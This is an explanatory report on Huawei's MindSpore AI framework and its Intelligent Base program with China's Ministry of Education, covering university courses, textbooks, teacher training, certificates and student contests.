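# Huawei MindSpore in Chinese university education and the Intelligent Base program

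## What MindSpore and the Intelligent Base program are

MindSpore (昇思) is an AI framework, software that developers use to define, train and run neural networks. The Chinese technology company Huawei designed it to work closely with Ascend (昇腾), its own line of AI processors, and has offered it as free, open-source code since March 2020. MindSpore's best-known foreign counterpart is PyTorch, developed by Facebook's research laboratory.

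Intelligent Base (智能基座) is a program run by Huawei and China's Ministry of Education to bring MindSpore and many other Huawei technologies into leading Chinese universities. It began in September 2020 with 72 institutions and entered a second stage in 2025. The universities build Huawei's tools into ordinary degree courses, while Huawei supplies equipment and helps train the teachers. Most public information about the program comes from Huawei or participating universities, and much of it is from accounts of signing ceremonies, where problems are unlikely to be discussed.

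### From Python code to the chip

A framework saves its users from doing a lot of calculus by hand. A simple model, for example, predicts a number y from an input x with the formula y = wx + b, where w and b are the weights that training has to find. Suppose w is 2, b is 1 and x is 3, and the right answer is 5. The model predicts 7, so the squared error is 4. Reducing the error requires its slope with respect to each weight, which is 2(y − 5)x, or 12, for w and 2(y − 5), or 4, for b. Subtracting a hundredth of each slope from its weight gives w = 1.88 and b = 0.96, which lowers the prediction to 6.6 and the squared error to 2.56. Training repeats this step many times.

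Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so nobody derives the slopes by hand. A student writes only the forward calculation, in the programming language Python, and the framework computes the slopes by automatic differentiation. It breaks the calculation into simple operations whose slopes it can look up, saves the intermediate results on the way forward, and combines the slopes on the way back. This description comes from the *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* (2022) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry.

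MindSpore turns the student's program into a computational graph, in which each node is an operator, a basic computation such as a matrix multiplication. In dynamic mode, it runs each operation as it comes, which makes mistakes easier to find. In static mode, it builds the whole graph before running it, which is less flexible but faster, partly because it can then merge several small operators into one.

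The layer below MindSpore is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. In *Industry Ecosystem*, Huawei calls it the basic AI software of Ascend. CANN supplies a version of each operator programmed for the Ascend chip and manages its execution there. If a researcher invents a computation that has no operator, somebody has to write one, and Huawei has a programming language for this, Ascend C. The chip is the bottom layer and does the arithmetic. The American chipmaker Nvidia has a layer equivalent to CANN, called CUDA, and PyTorch was developed on it.

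Ascend chips and MindSpore can be used separately, although Huawei markets them as parts of a single "stack." Ascend chips can also run PyTorch programs through an adapter that Huawei maintains, so a student can learn to use Ascend without MindSpore. MindSpore also runs on an ordinary laptop processor. A course on "Ascend AI" may therefore involve a lot of MindSpore or very little.

### Why China wanted its own framework

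In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from selling American technology to a listed firm without a license. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign manufacturers make for Huawei using American tools. Huawei lost access to Google's apps for its new phones, and then to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its most advanced chips.

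Neither measure stopped Chinese students and companies from using PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, which are both open source. The case for a Chinese framework therefore has to rest on something other than access, and CAICT based its case largely on the link to hardware. It compared frameworks to operating systems, noting that Windows had become bound to Intel's chips, and Android and iOS to Arm's. It wrote that the pairing of "AI framework + compute chip" sets the main technical route of the AI industry to a certain extent. If that is right, a country that makes its own AI chips but uses a foreign framework depends on the framework's maintainers to support those chips well. Poor support would be less serious than a sudden cutoff, but it is more plausible.

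CAICT's figures from January 2022 show how far behind the Chinese frameworks started. PyTorch accounted for 58.56% of the 2021 research papers that used any AI framework, and TensorFlow for 12.38%. On GitHub, the American-owned site where most of the world's open-source developers keep their code, TensorFlow had 163,000 stars (which users give to projects that interest them), PyTorch 53,700 and MindSpore 2,700. Baidu's PaddlePaddle, a Chinese framework released four years before MindSpore, had 17,500. MindSpore did lead on Gitee, a Chinese equivalent of GitHub, with 6,100 stars, and CAICT called it the most active Chinese framework based on its code submissions. These figures are nearly five years old and are useful only as history. CAICT's parent ministry also wants Chinese frameworks to succeed, but that hardly weakens the evidence that they were behind.

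CAICT saw universities as one way to catch up. It cited Intelligent Base (the English translation has "Intelligent Center") as Huawei's effort in universities. It also reported that Baidu had trained more than 3,000 university teachers on PaddlePaddle and supported a separate set of Ministry projects.

### The 2020 selection and the agreements

The program's official name is 教育部-华为"智能基座"产教融合协同育人基地, roughly the "Ministry of Education–Huawei 'Intelligent Base' for joint education by industry and universities". The name appears in Northeast Normal University's *领导参考* (2020), a digest for its leaders, which reprinted a report from East China Normal University in Shanghai. According to that report, the Ministry launched the program in September 2020.

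The count of 72 comes from China University of Geosciences' *CUG and Huawei Establish “Intelligent Base”* (2021), which says the Ministry selected Peking University, Tsinghua University, Renmin University of China, China University of Geosciences and 68 others in a September 2020 notice. The notice does not appear to be available online, so outsiders cannot check its wording or learn how the Ministry chose. The number is at least consistent with MindSpore's course announcement *【卓越工程师产教融合实践课程】第1期 领航华为课程* (2022), in which Huawei's instructors claim experience building courses at more than 70 Intelligent Base universities.

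After selection, each university signed its own agreement with Huawei. East China Normal University signed on September 26, 2020, within weeks of the launch, and China University of Geosciences signed on April 6, 2021. Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI Curriculum* records that Sun Yat-sen University started its version, called "Smart Base" in English, in 2021. The Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology held its ceremony around May 2022, according to Beijing Institute of Technology's *Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen campus* (2022).

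The clearest summary of such an agreement is in the report from China University of Geosciences. Huawei provides teaching hardware and software from three product families: Ascend, Kunpeng (鲲鹏) general-purpose server processors, and Huawei Cloud, its rented computing service. The partners develop courses on these products, tailored to industry needs. Teachers get training in the technologies, and students get clubs, developer contests, forums and help with entrepreneurship. The report does not mention MindSpore by name; if students encounter it, they do so through the Ascend courses.

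In return, the university mostly contributes its curriculum. East China Normal University committed to building 21 courses with Huawei, including one on artificial intelligence. It also promised to set up a management system for the base on campus and to provide the setting and conditions for the work. Chongqing University's *CQU and Huawei sign an agreement to co-build “Intelligent Substrate”* adds internships and employment, so the agreement there concerns recruitment as well as teaching. At the signing ceremony, Zhang Shunmao, a Huawei senior vice president, said the university had already supplied the company with many talented people.

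### Money and obligations

None of these reports gives a sum. There are traces of money elsewhere. Hefei University of Technology's *Notice on the Selection of Teaching and Scholarship Awards* (2023) describes a teaching award and a scholarship that Huawei donated, and ties both to the university's Intelligent Base agreement. Huawei writes of a "Golden Course" scheme within the program that produced two "well-funded" courses, without saying how well funded. (The subjects were databases and the internal organization of computers, neither of them AI.)

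The obligations are even less clear, because the universities' accounts are news items rather than contracts. They omit the terms that would matter most for judging the program: how long the agreements run, who owns the equipment afterwards, whether a university must teach a minimum number of Huawei-based courses, and whether professors are free to teach a class with PyTorch instead. Nothing in the accounts indicates that the agreements are exclusive, but a report on a ceremony probably wouldn't mention it if they were.

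The Ministry of Education's *教育部办公厅关于印发《教育部产学合作协同育人项目管理办法》的通知* (2020) sets general rules for education projects that companies support. Under these rules, the government "sets the stage", companies provide support, and universities connect with the companies. Article 3 encourages companies not to make direct commercial gain their goal. The signing reports do not mention these rules, and it is unclear whether Intelligent Base falls under them. Even if it does, Article 3 is a weak constraint because it only encourages companies to comply. Giving a computer science department free servers brings in no immediate revenue, but it may still benefit the company commercially if the students later ask their employers for the same servers.

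### One part of a larger package

Intelligent Base appears to cover more than MindSpore. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) matches its own classes in operating systems, databases, parallel programming and machine learning to Huawei counterparts.

MindSpore is one item in a larger package of hardware and software listed in a standard for a different training scheme. The MIIT Education and Examination Center's *“根技术联合创新人才产教融合基地与根技术联合创新人才培养基地”建设标准(2023版)* (2023) requires a training site of at least 500 square meters, with equipment for 50 or more students at a time in each of at least two specialties. The list includes Kunpeng servers, Ascend-based servers and small development boards from Huawei's Atlas range, the openEuler operating system and the openGauss database (both of which began at Huawei), and CANN and MindSpore for AI work.

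That scheme is separate from Intelligent Base, and readers could confuse other Huawei programs with Intelligent Base too. Huawei sets up "Kunpeng & Ascend" education bases at provincial universities, such as the one Henan University describes. It also runs the Huawei ICT Academy, a worldwide system of courses and certificates that dates from 2013. Of these programs, only Intelligent Base carries the Ministry's name and began with a Ministry selection.

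### Intelligent Base 2.0

In 2025 universities began signing agreements for a second stage. Hefei University of Technology (2025) held its ceremony on August 13, where Wu Wenming, assistant to the dean of its computer science school, named the new fields: HarmonyOS, industrial software, the Rust programming language and EDA. HarmonyOS is the operating system that replaced Android on Huawei's phones. EDA, or electronic design automation, is software for designing chips, and American suppliers dominate it. The list seems to reflect the skills Huawei needs more than a strict program of replacing foreign software, because it includes Rust, an open-source language that began at Mozilla, the American maker of the Firefox browser, and that no Chinese company controls.

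Cao Xinfang, who heads the project at Huawei, set out the other changes at Hefei. The program is to expand into disciplines other than computer science and to include postgraduates as well as undergraduates. Teaching is to move from coursework towards what the university's English text calls "native innovation practice", which presumably means original projects built directly on Huawei's platforms. Huawei promised more investment, again without giving a figure. The university's vice president, Ding Lijian, said he hoped Huawei would increase its support, so the amount may not have been settled when the two sides signed.

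Nankai University followed on October 20, with Cao again signing for Huawei (Nankai University, 2025). The university's account does not repeat the list of new fields, so its version of 2.0 may differ from Hefei's, as may other universities' versions. Zha Jun, a Huawei board member, said at the event that the company faces both opportunities and challenges in HarmonyOS, artificial intelligence and computing platforms.

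### What the partners say they want

Yang Qingshan, Nankai University's Communist Party secretary, said he wanted the partnership to contribute to China's "high-level technological self-reliance". East China Normal University spoke of training people who can solve problems in key core fields, which means much the same thing in Chinese policy language.

The bluntest statement about frameworks is in the 2022 MindSpore announcement, which describes a postgraduate course that Huawei built with Beihang University in Beijing. It presents MindSpore as 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") and as a way for China to 避免框架卡脖子 ("avoid being choked at the framework"). The idiom, literally a hand around the neck, is the usual Chinese expression for a technology that a foreign supplier could cut off, so Chinese readers would understand "foreign" even though the text omits the word. Because the announcement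 describes one course and is not an Intelligent Base agreement, it is better evidence of how Huawei and Beihang present MindSpore than of the Ministry's intentions in 2020.

Huawei has also stated a narrower aim. Zhang told his audience at Chongqing that the agreement was meant to train people for the Kunpeng and Atlas computing industry, the business around Huawei's own processors. Graduates who use MindSpore serve both aims, because it is both Chinese and Huawei's. But a graduate who works in PaddlePaddle helps China's self-reliance in frameworks and does little for Huawei. One who runs PyTorch on Ascend chips helps Huawei's hardware business but still depends on a framework that began at Facebook.

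## How Huawei's technology enters courses, textbooks and teacher training

### Existing courses and their Huawei counterparts

A 2025 list from Beijing Institute of Technology pairs the university's courses with "corresponding Huawei courses" (对应华为课程). Of its 54 entries, 36 are under Kunpeng and Ascend, 12 under Huawei Cloud, 4 under HarmonyOS and 2 under general software. Most entries are standard subjects, such as C programming and operating systems, that students would take even without Huawei's involvement.

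Sun Xin's 48-hour course on deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers, closely matches its Huawei counterpart, which has the same name. Other courses have less in common with their counterparts. A 32-hour course on Newton's rings, the circular pattern that appears where a curved lens rests on flat glass, is also matched with deep learning. A data structures course whose title specifies the language C++ is matched with "Rust and data structures".

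The hours are hard to interpret. A practical course on AI and big data has 9 hours and corresponds to both deep learning and machine learning. Another 9-hour entry corresponds to AI programming, and a 3-hour one to an introduction to AI. These times are too short to teach the subjects. All three entries belong to one teacher, Luo Senlin, who may have counted only the Huawei part of longer courses while colleagues counted the whole course. The list has no note on this and gives no hours for Huawei Cloud, so the column's total would not measure how much Huawei material the university teaches.

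The list also doesn't show which framework students use. Of the 36 Kunpeng and Ascend entries, 20 relate to AI, and the rest are mostly about hardware, databases and programming, where an AI framework is of little use. Even those 20 may not involve much MindSpore. The university also teaches with Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle. Beijing Institute of Technology's *BIT's case study selected for 2025 Open Source Education Collection* (2025) describes a joint project with PaddlePaddle in which developers accepted 282 code contributions from students.

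The name Intelligent Base does not appear in the list, so the list may not be part of the program, but its headings fit. The program's 2023 scholarship criteria, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University posted, use the categories Kunpeng, Ascend and Huawei Cloud, and Hefei University of Technology named HarmonyOS and Rust among the fields for Intelligent Base 2.0.

### Courses built with Huawei

At Beihang University, Huawei's engineers do much of the teaching. The university and the company began offering joint graduate courses in January 2022, ran nine that spring and planned ten for the next academic year. One of the first nine, on open-source AI computing systems, focused mainly on MindSpore. According to MindSpore, the instructors included its chief scientist, Chen Lei, and a Huawei expert attended every class to answer questions.

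The Beihang course had 15 kinds of practical project, each with computing resources on Huawei's platform. The instructors directed students to the groups of developers who maintain parts of MindSpore and encouraged them to submit code. This is more ambitious than teaching students to use a framework, because contributors have to understand how it works internally. According to MindSpore's announcement, auditors attended more than 300 times over the semester, a figure that includes repeat visits by the same person. The announcement does not give the number of students who submitted code.

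Other universities offered shorter versions. In March 2023, a university teacher and a Huawei expert taught *AI010 AI Theoretical Basis and MindSpore Development Practice*, a 16-hour, one-credit undergraduate course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. At Nankai University, two Huawei engineers guided more than 60 students through three programming tasks in computer vision and machine translation.

*CCNU & Huawei*, an article by Wang, Xie and Dong of Central China Normal University in Wuhan, reports that 20 teachers there designed 21 courses with Huawei, on subjects including AI and cloud computing. It describes only some of them, such as databases and cloud computing, as focusing on how to use Huawei's products. The university also gives intensive training to a "Huawei Course Team" of 45 undergraduates a year, with a mentor for every two or three students. Student projects have included a program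 that detects objects in images using MindSpore and another built on CANN. The article, published in Huawei's own magazine, says students' practical abilities "have already greatly improved" but gives no test results.

The university's two "Golden Courses" were unrelated to MindSpore, but the same scheme also produced a MindSpore course at Lanzhou University. Yuan Lei, an associate professor there, built an online practical course on AI in wireless communication. According to MindSpore's announcement, it begins with AI, Python and the basics of deep learning, then teaches MindSpore and the mathematical software Matlab. The last three chapters apply these tools to radio signals. In one, students train a network to identify, from the received signal alone, how the sender encoded data onto the radio wave.

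In each Lanzhou exercise, students complete partly written code to load and prepare the data, build the network, then train and test it. Teachers elsewhere can send the exercises directly to their own classes. The course is much stronger evidence of MindSpore teaching than an entry on a list, because the framework has its own chapter and students need it for the later work. The course also includes Matlab, which shows that a Golden Course can use American software.

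Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou spread Huawei's technology more widely. Peking University's account describes a five-tier curriculum there. General courses, such as an introduction to AI, are open to all students. Foundational courses cover subjects such as machine learning, core courses go on to deep learning, and the other two tiers are for laboratory work and applications. One of the applied courses teaches the Robot Operating System, open-source robotics software that began in the United States. The university has developed 85 courses that incorporate Kunpeng, Ascend or Huawei Cloud, and more than 3,200 students have taken part. The account doesn't mention MindSpore, and the totals don't show how many courses or students used it.

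A course can also use Ascend chips without teaching students much about training a neural network. Hao and Yang, associate professors at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, write that their machine learning course lacked devices and that the technology was hard for beginners. The university used Huawei's developer kits to build a cluster that students can use remotely. The cluster runs pretrained models, so even students who know nothing about AI can change the style of a picture or detect objects in it.

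### Drawing an anime face with two networks

On September 24, 2022, Huawei and Jinan University in Guangzhou held an Intelligent Base event on campus. MindSpore (2022) reports that Liu Zhidan, one of its senior engineers, presented the framework and then led students through an exercise in generating an anime avatar. This was a one-off event outside the regular curriculum, but the exercise is also an official tutorial.

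MindSpore's *Generating Cartoon Head Portrait via DCGAN* uses 70,171 anime faces, each 96 by 96 pixels. A DCGAN, or deep convolutional generative adversarial network, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the dataset.

The discriminator uses convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This detects patterns such as edges and helps reduce the image to a single probability. The generator uses transposed convolution, which spreads each number over a patch of a larger grid. In *DCGAN生成漫画头像*, a version of the lab on an Ascend developers' site, the generator's last three transposed convolution layers have a 4 × 4 grid of weights, a step of 2 and a padding of 1. Each layer therefore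 doubles the image's width from n pixels to 2(n − 1) + 4 − 2 = 2n. A standard DCGAN starts from a 4 × 4 grid and doubles it four times to produce a 64 × 64 image.

Training adjusts each network's weights to reduce a number called its loss. Suppose the discriminator gives a real face a probability of 0.9 of being real and a generated face 0.2. Its loss is −ln(0.9) − ln(1 − 0.2), or about 0.33. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator gives its image a higher probability of being real, so here it is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.5, its loss drops to about 0.69. The discriminator's weights are then adjusted to detect the better fakes, and training continues to alternate between the two networks. In the ideal case, the generated faces become so realistic that the discriminator can distinguish them from real ones no better than chance.

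None of this is specific to Huawei. *DCGAN Tutorial* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains the same kind of network in PyTorch, using celebrity photographs, and first appeared before MindSpore was open source.

### What changes between PyTorch and MindSpore

According to a migration guide from MindSpore, the programmer in both frameworks defines a network, runs it forward, computes the gradients and updates the weights. The frameworks differ mostly in names and in how their components are combined.

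| Task | PyTorch | MindSpore |
|---|---|---|
| Define a network | Extend `nn.Module` | Extend `nn.Cell` |
| Write the forward calculation | `forward` | `construct` |
| Add a fully connected layer | `nn.Linear` | `nn.Dense` |
| Compute the slopes | Call `loss.backward()` | Make a function with `mindspore.grad()`, then call it |
| Update the weights | Call `optim.step()` | Pass the slopes to the optimizer |
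| Group the training data into batches | Set an option in `DataLoader` | Call a separate `batch` method |

The first three rows are little more than changes of vocabulary. *上手 MindSpore* ("Getting started with MindSpore") (昇思MindSpore, 2025) tells beginners that `nn.Cell` plays a similar role to `nn.Module` and promises to get them started in ten minutes.

The code that computes the slopes needs more changes. PyTorch stores the slopes alongside the weights, where the optimizer reads them. In MindSpore, according to the MindSpore guide, the programmer creates a function that returns the slopes, then passes the slopes to the optimizer. For the avatar lab, this means reorganizing the training loop for both networks, but their layers and losses can stay the same.

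Static mode can cause more trouble because its compiler supports only part of Python. Code that works in dynamic mode may need changes before it runs in static mode.

Students can avoid most of MindSpore's vocabulary by using MindTorch, an adapter that runs on top of the framework and accepts networks written with PyTorch's `Module` and `forward`. But some variable names clash with ones already in use, and custom rules for computing gradients have to follow MindSpore's format.

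A student who has built a DCGAN in either PyTorch or MindSpore could probably rebuild it in the other within days. This makes it easier for Huawei to win over PyTorch users, as Central China Normal University's training camps try to do. Wang and colleagues write that experts taught students who already knew about large language models to apply their PyTorch experience to MindSpore. These students then worked on ChatGLM, a Chinese language model. But a graduate of a MindSpore course can go back to PyTorch just as easily, so teaching MindSpore does not by itself tie anyone to it.

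### Textbooks

Chen Lei, who taught on the Beihang course, wrote one of the early MindSpore textbooks. Tsinghua University Press published the Chinese edition, 《深度学习与MindSpore实践》, in 2020, and Springer published Yunhui Zeng's English translation the next year. *Deep Learning and Practice with MindSpore* (Chen, 2021) has 14 chapters and 394 pages, and its subjects include convolutional networks, networks for sequences, learning from unlabeled data and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most of these would appear in any deep learning textbook, so a teacher could build an ordinary course around the book and have students do the exercises in MindSpore. Lanzhou's course lists the Chinese edition as one of three reference books.

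About half of Huawei's *Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023) covers the company's own products. Springer and Posts & Telecom Press in Beijing published it jointly as an official textbook for the Huawei ICT Academy, and it is free to read online. The first three of its eight chapters introduce AI, machine learning and deep learning. Chapter 4 teaches frameworks through Google's TensorFlow 2.0 and gives PyTorch only about a page. Chapter 5 covers MindSpore and ends with a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The last three chapters cover Huawei's Atlas hardware, its AI platform for phones and other devices, and its cloud services.

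That balance is understandable in a vendor's textbook, but a student who used only this book would get a distorted picture of the field. PyTorch was already the leading framework in research when Huawei finished the preface in December 2021.

In 2019, before Intelligent Base existed, Huawei began planning a larger set of books with the editorial board of a national AI textbook series. Huawei's *Universities and Enterprises Collaborate to Produce AI Textbooks* describes the set as nine practical textbooks based on Huawei Cloud and Ascend. University professors, Huawei's experts and Higher Education Press developed them together and had all nine ready for publication by the end of 2020. Most of the chief editors were deans, or held similar posts, at the first 35 universities approved to offer AI degrees. They were well placed to put the books on their own reading lists, but Huawei does not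 report sales or how many courses adopted the books.

Intelligent Base has since added an incentive scheme for teaching materials. In 2024 the scheme included a textbook on operating systems. Hao and Yang say their university wrote the book with Huawei and centered it on openEuler.

### Training the teachers

A teacher who learned deep learning with PyTorch has to rewrite exercises and learn new error messages before teaching it with MindSpore. Huawei tries to reduce that work through shared materials and training. David Wang, a Huawei executive director, writes in *Technology + Practice* (2025) that the company is working with a group of universities, led by Wuhan University of Technology, on a "virtual MindSpore teaching and research team" for deep learning. The team connects teachers at several sites. Wang credits it with "great strides" in developing new teachers but doesn't say how many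 it has trained.

The Huawei ICT Academy has reportedly certified more than 11,000 teachers and aims for at least 20,000. These teachers work around the world in 22 technical fields, so the total is little help in estimating how many Chinese professors can teach MindSpore.

Huawei and Beijing Normal University ran a more specific course on April 26 and 27, 2025, for university teachers whose subjects include large AI models. MindSpore's notice, *2025年华为基础软件师资培训昇思大模型创新应用与工程实践师资培训* (2025), listed practice in training a model, adapting it to an industry, compressing it and putting it into use. Participants would build an AI teaching assistant that looks up relevant documents before it answers. They would also work with the Chinese model DeepSeek on an Orange Pi, a small computer board, and learn to train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

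Tuition was free, although teachers paid for their own travel and lodging. In return, they had to use Huawei's platform for their students' online learning afterwards, so Huawei gained a class of users for each teacher it trained. The requirement applies to the platform, not MindSpore specifically. The notice doesn't specify how long it lasts or whether anyone checks compliance, so a teacher could presumably meet it with a single assignment.

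Universities can also pay teachers who take part. Under its Intelligent Base award rules, Nankai University offers teachers 5,000 yuan (about $700) a year. Teachers can qualify by teaching a partnership course if they already hold the title "pioneer teacher", help develop the course and take part in Huawei's training. They can also qualify by supervising successful student projects or contest entries that use Huawei's technology. The rules apply to teachers of "signed courses" (已签约课程), so the partnership at Nankai includes agreements on individual courses. The stated purpose is to encourage teachers and students to learn and apply Huawei's technologies. The payment is small for a professor, but it rewards work that might otherwise not benefit a research career.

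### The first AI Practice Lab

In March 2026 Beijing Institute of Technology and Huawei opened what they call the world's first AI Practice Laboratory, intended for students of AI and of other subjects such as chemistry, law and economics. The university's *BIT and Huawei launch world's first AI practice lab* describes a course there for first-year undergraduates, developed with Huawei and the training company ChinaSoft International EduTech. Students work with Chinese AI processors, large models, frameworks, HarmonyOS and robots.

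The university says the course reduces reliance on PyTorch, ROS and computing on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes. Its 2025 list left the choice of framework to teachers, but this course aims to steer students away from PyTorch in their first year, before most of them are used to it.

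## Certificates, contests and research grants

Outside their courses, students can earn professional certificates and contest prizes from Huawei, and researchers can apply for grants. The certificates and contests mostly reward skill with Ascend chips and Huawei's cloud services. The research fund is more closely tied to MindSpore because it pays for work done in that framework.

### What the AI certificates test

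Huawei certifies people at three levels, which its training subsidiary, 浙江华为 (2024), describes as engineer (HCIA), senior engineer (HCIP) and expert (HCIE). The entry-level AI certificate, HCIA-AI, costs $200 and is valid for three years. Candidates take a 90-minute exam at a test center and need 600 of 1,000 points to pass. Most of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false.

MindSpore makes up 3% of this exam, according to Huawei Cloud's published weights. General introductions to AI, machine learning and deep learning account for half, "mainstream" frameworks for 18% and a practical component for 17%. The remaining 12% is split among Huawei's Atlas hardware, cloud AI services and AI platform for phones and other devices, with no separate heading for CANN.

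If the points follow these weights, a candidate who missed every question under the MindSpore heading would lose about 30 points. The practical component may also involve MindSpore, so its share of the exam could be higher, but a candidate could probably pass without knowing the framework well.

Huawei's *HCIA-AI V3.0 Exam Outline* (2020) uses the same headings. Apart from the practical component, they also match the eight chapters of the Huawei ICT Academy textbook, in order. The chapters on Huawei's products account for only 15% of the exam, so a student short of time would do better to study the others.

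The syllabus has changed since then. In November 2025 the library of the China University of Petroleum in Beijing said that HCIA-AI also covers large models, and that it is for engineers who can use "general-purpose development frameworks" (通用开发框架). It also described a newer "3+1" route, in which students earn three short "micro-certificates", in coding with AI, AI agents and Huawei's own AI technologies, and then take one upgrade exam.

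The library ran a quiz with Huawei's certification program and 51CTO, an online training company. Students had 20 minutes to answer ten questions. The top 50 won vouchers for all four exams, and another 300 won vouchers for the three micro-certificates. Certification can be expensive for students without a voucher, especially if they also pay for preparation. SZIIT's *HCIA-AI*, a course page from a college in Shenzhen, lists seven days of training for 3,600 yuan (about $500), excluding the exam fee.

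The next level up, the HCIP exam for AI developers, is no more focused on MindSpore. It costs $300 and also lasts 90 minutes. In the 2024 version from Huawei Cloud, the theory and uses of image processing make up 26% of the exam, and speech and language make up 10% each. ModelArts, Huawei's cloud service for building and training models, accounts for 4%, and an overview of the company's AI strategy and products accounts for 2%. Neither MindSpore nor CANN has a separate heading.

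Huawei Cloud also offers developer certificates at three levels, separate from the HCIA series and Huawei's certificates for Ascend developers. The entry-level AI certificate comes with four laboratory exercises and a course that includes making brand posters with Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed outside China. The professional-level certificate, *HCCDP-AI*, has 19 exercises. Both exams have a practical part, which makes them a better test of whether someone can build something, though the training is mainly for customers of Huawei's cloud.

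### How the ICT Academy differs from Intelligent Base

Huawei brings its certificates to campuses mainly through the Huawei ICT Academy. Universities and colleges that join get Huawei's courses and certificate syllabuses, and their teachers can train to teach them. Huawei-approved local partners help run the academies. Huawei says more than 3,000 universities worldwide had joined by the end of 2024 and that the academies had trained over 1.3 million students.

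ICT Academy courses prepare students for Huawei's certificates, and universities can join the academy without the Ministry selecting them. Students in Intelligent Base courses earn university credit whether or not they take a Huawei exam.

A university can take part in both Intelligent Base and the ICT Academy. Lanzhou University built its MindSpore course through Intelligent Base's Golden Course scheme, then hosted a summer camp in 2026 under the ICT Academy's name. Outsiders would struggle to tell which results at Lanzhou came from Intelligent Base.

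### The Huawei ICT Competition

The ICT Academy includes an annual contest, the Huawei ICT Competition. More than 220,000 students and teachers from over 2,000 institutions in more than 100 countries and regions registered for the 2025–26 round, according to *华为ICT大赛收官* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal. All 177 teams in the global final in Shenzhen received an award, and 18 won the grand prize.

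A press release, 美通社's *第十届华为ICT大赛收官* (2026), has the same registration figures, so the two counts are unlikely to be independent. Registering takes little effort, and the totals don't separate Chinese contestants from others or AI from Huawei's other subjects.

Much of the contest's AI content is in its cloud track. Huawei's *HICT Competition 2025–26 Exam Outline Cloud Track* (2025) describes a first round of 60 questions, worth 1,000 points, to be answered in 60 minutes. The subjects ranged from cloud migration to large language models, and included ModelArts and Pangu, Huawei's family of large models. In the previous edition, AI made up 40–45% of the exam, and contestants who advanced worked in teams of three on laboratory tasks, according to Huawei's *ICT24 Cloud track* (2024). A Huawei outline for 2023–24 lists MindSpore, Ascend and Atlas among the topics. Universities outside China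 posted these outlines, so the Chinese rounds may differ.

Huawei's certificates earn contestants bonus points in the first round. Under the 2025–26 outline, a recent HCIA in a relevant subject is worth 50 points, an HCIP 100 and an HCIE 200. The bonus for an HCIE, the expert-level certificate, equals a fifth of the marks on the paper. For a student who wants to reach the next round, these points are a more immediate reason to pay for a certification exam than the hope that an employer will value the certificate.

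At the closing ceremony in June 2026, Peng Honghua, who heads strategy and business development for Huawei's ICT business, announced a new track for the next round, in which contestants in China will develop operators for Ascend chips. The track is much harder to cram for than a multiple-choice exam because contestants have to write code, debug it and make it run fast.

### A national contest with an Ascend track

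Huawei also has a large part in C4-AI, the AI innovation contest of the China Collegiate Computing Contest, though the contest doesn't carry the company's name. A national association for computer education in universities organizes it, and Zhejiang University and Huawei jointly run it, according to 中华网's *国赛创新竞技舞台开启* (2026). The contest held its ninth edition in 2026. It is on the China Association of Higher Education's list for its national ranking of student contests, so a prize can help the university's standing as well as the student's résumé.

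The 2026 edition had two tracks, one based on Huawei's HarmonyOS and the other on its Ascend technology. Students could form teams across universities and subjects, and had to submit their first entries by July 26. These details come from promotional articles on 中华网, a Chinese news portal, which are useful for the rules but less useful for judging the contest's effects.

In the Ascend track, each team moved a widely used model from GPUs to Ascend chips by writing a "skill", a package of instructions that an AI agent can follow to do the job automatically. The teams then used CANN and related tools to make the model run faster, and applied it to a problem in a field such as medicine, education or finance.

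中华网's *探索算力极限，C4-AI昇腾赛道为自主AI计算平台打造未来工程师* (2026) describes judging that became more demanding with each round. Teams first had to show that their approach was feasible. In the second round, they submitted a report comparing the model's performance before and after their improvements. In the final, they presented and demonstrated their work, and the judges checked that the gains were reproducible.

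中华网's *技术实力PK之外，C4-AI在寻找什么样的答案？* (2026) gives a skill that cuts a model's response time by 30% as an example of what would impress the judges. It might do this by merging operators, reusing memory or storing the model's numbers with fewer digits. A good skill would also let the next developer move a model to Ascend with much less expertise. That may help Huawei more than training one more specialist, though it also makes specialists' knowledge less scarce.

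中华网 acknowledges that university AI teaching has long centered on GPUs and that students have had little contact with Chinese chips. It presents the track as a way for thousands of students to gain experience with them. Contest teams have to port mainstream models to Ascend, but the articles do not say that they have to use MindSpore.

The final took place in Nanjing in November 2026. Two students from Hangzhou Dianzi University won a first prize and a third prize in the Ascend track (张, 2026, *全国一等奖、三等奖各一个！杭州两名大学生在国产AI领域“跑”出风采*).

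### From a compulsory course to a contest at Fuzhou University

Fuzhou University, in southeastern China, has connected its courses to the new operator track. Its computer science students take compulsory second-year courses in Ascend programming and HarmonyOS. In the third year they can choose a practical course on Chinese AI frameworks and a Huawei project course. The source is *以训促赛砺本领，深耕昇腾启新程* (2026), an article on the Fujian news site 东南网 with text from a provincial alliance that promotes AI.

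On October 24 and 25, 2026, more than 70 students and teachers from the computer science college attended a camp on CANN there. Su Bowen, an algorithm researcher at Huawei, taught both days. He began with the basics of AI, Ascend processors and CANN, and in the afternoon moved on to writing operators in Ascend C, with exercises.

An operator usually has to divide its work into small pieces because the fast memory beside a processor core is limited. To add two long lists of numbers, for example, a student's program copies a block from each list into the fast memory, adds them, copies the result back, and repeats this for the next block. With eight blocks and one microsecond for each of the three steps, doing everything in order takes 24 microseconds.

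The student can save time by overlapping the steps. While the chip adds one block, it can load the next and send back the previous result. The first result is then ready after three microseconds and another follows every microsecond, so all eight blocks take 10 microseconds. In real operators, the steps take different times and the data may not divide evenly into blocks. Much of the skill is in choosing the block size and keeping every part of the chip busy. PyTorch and MindSpore normally hide these details from their users.

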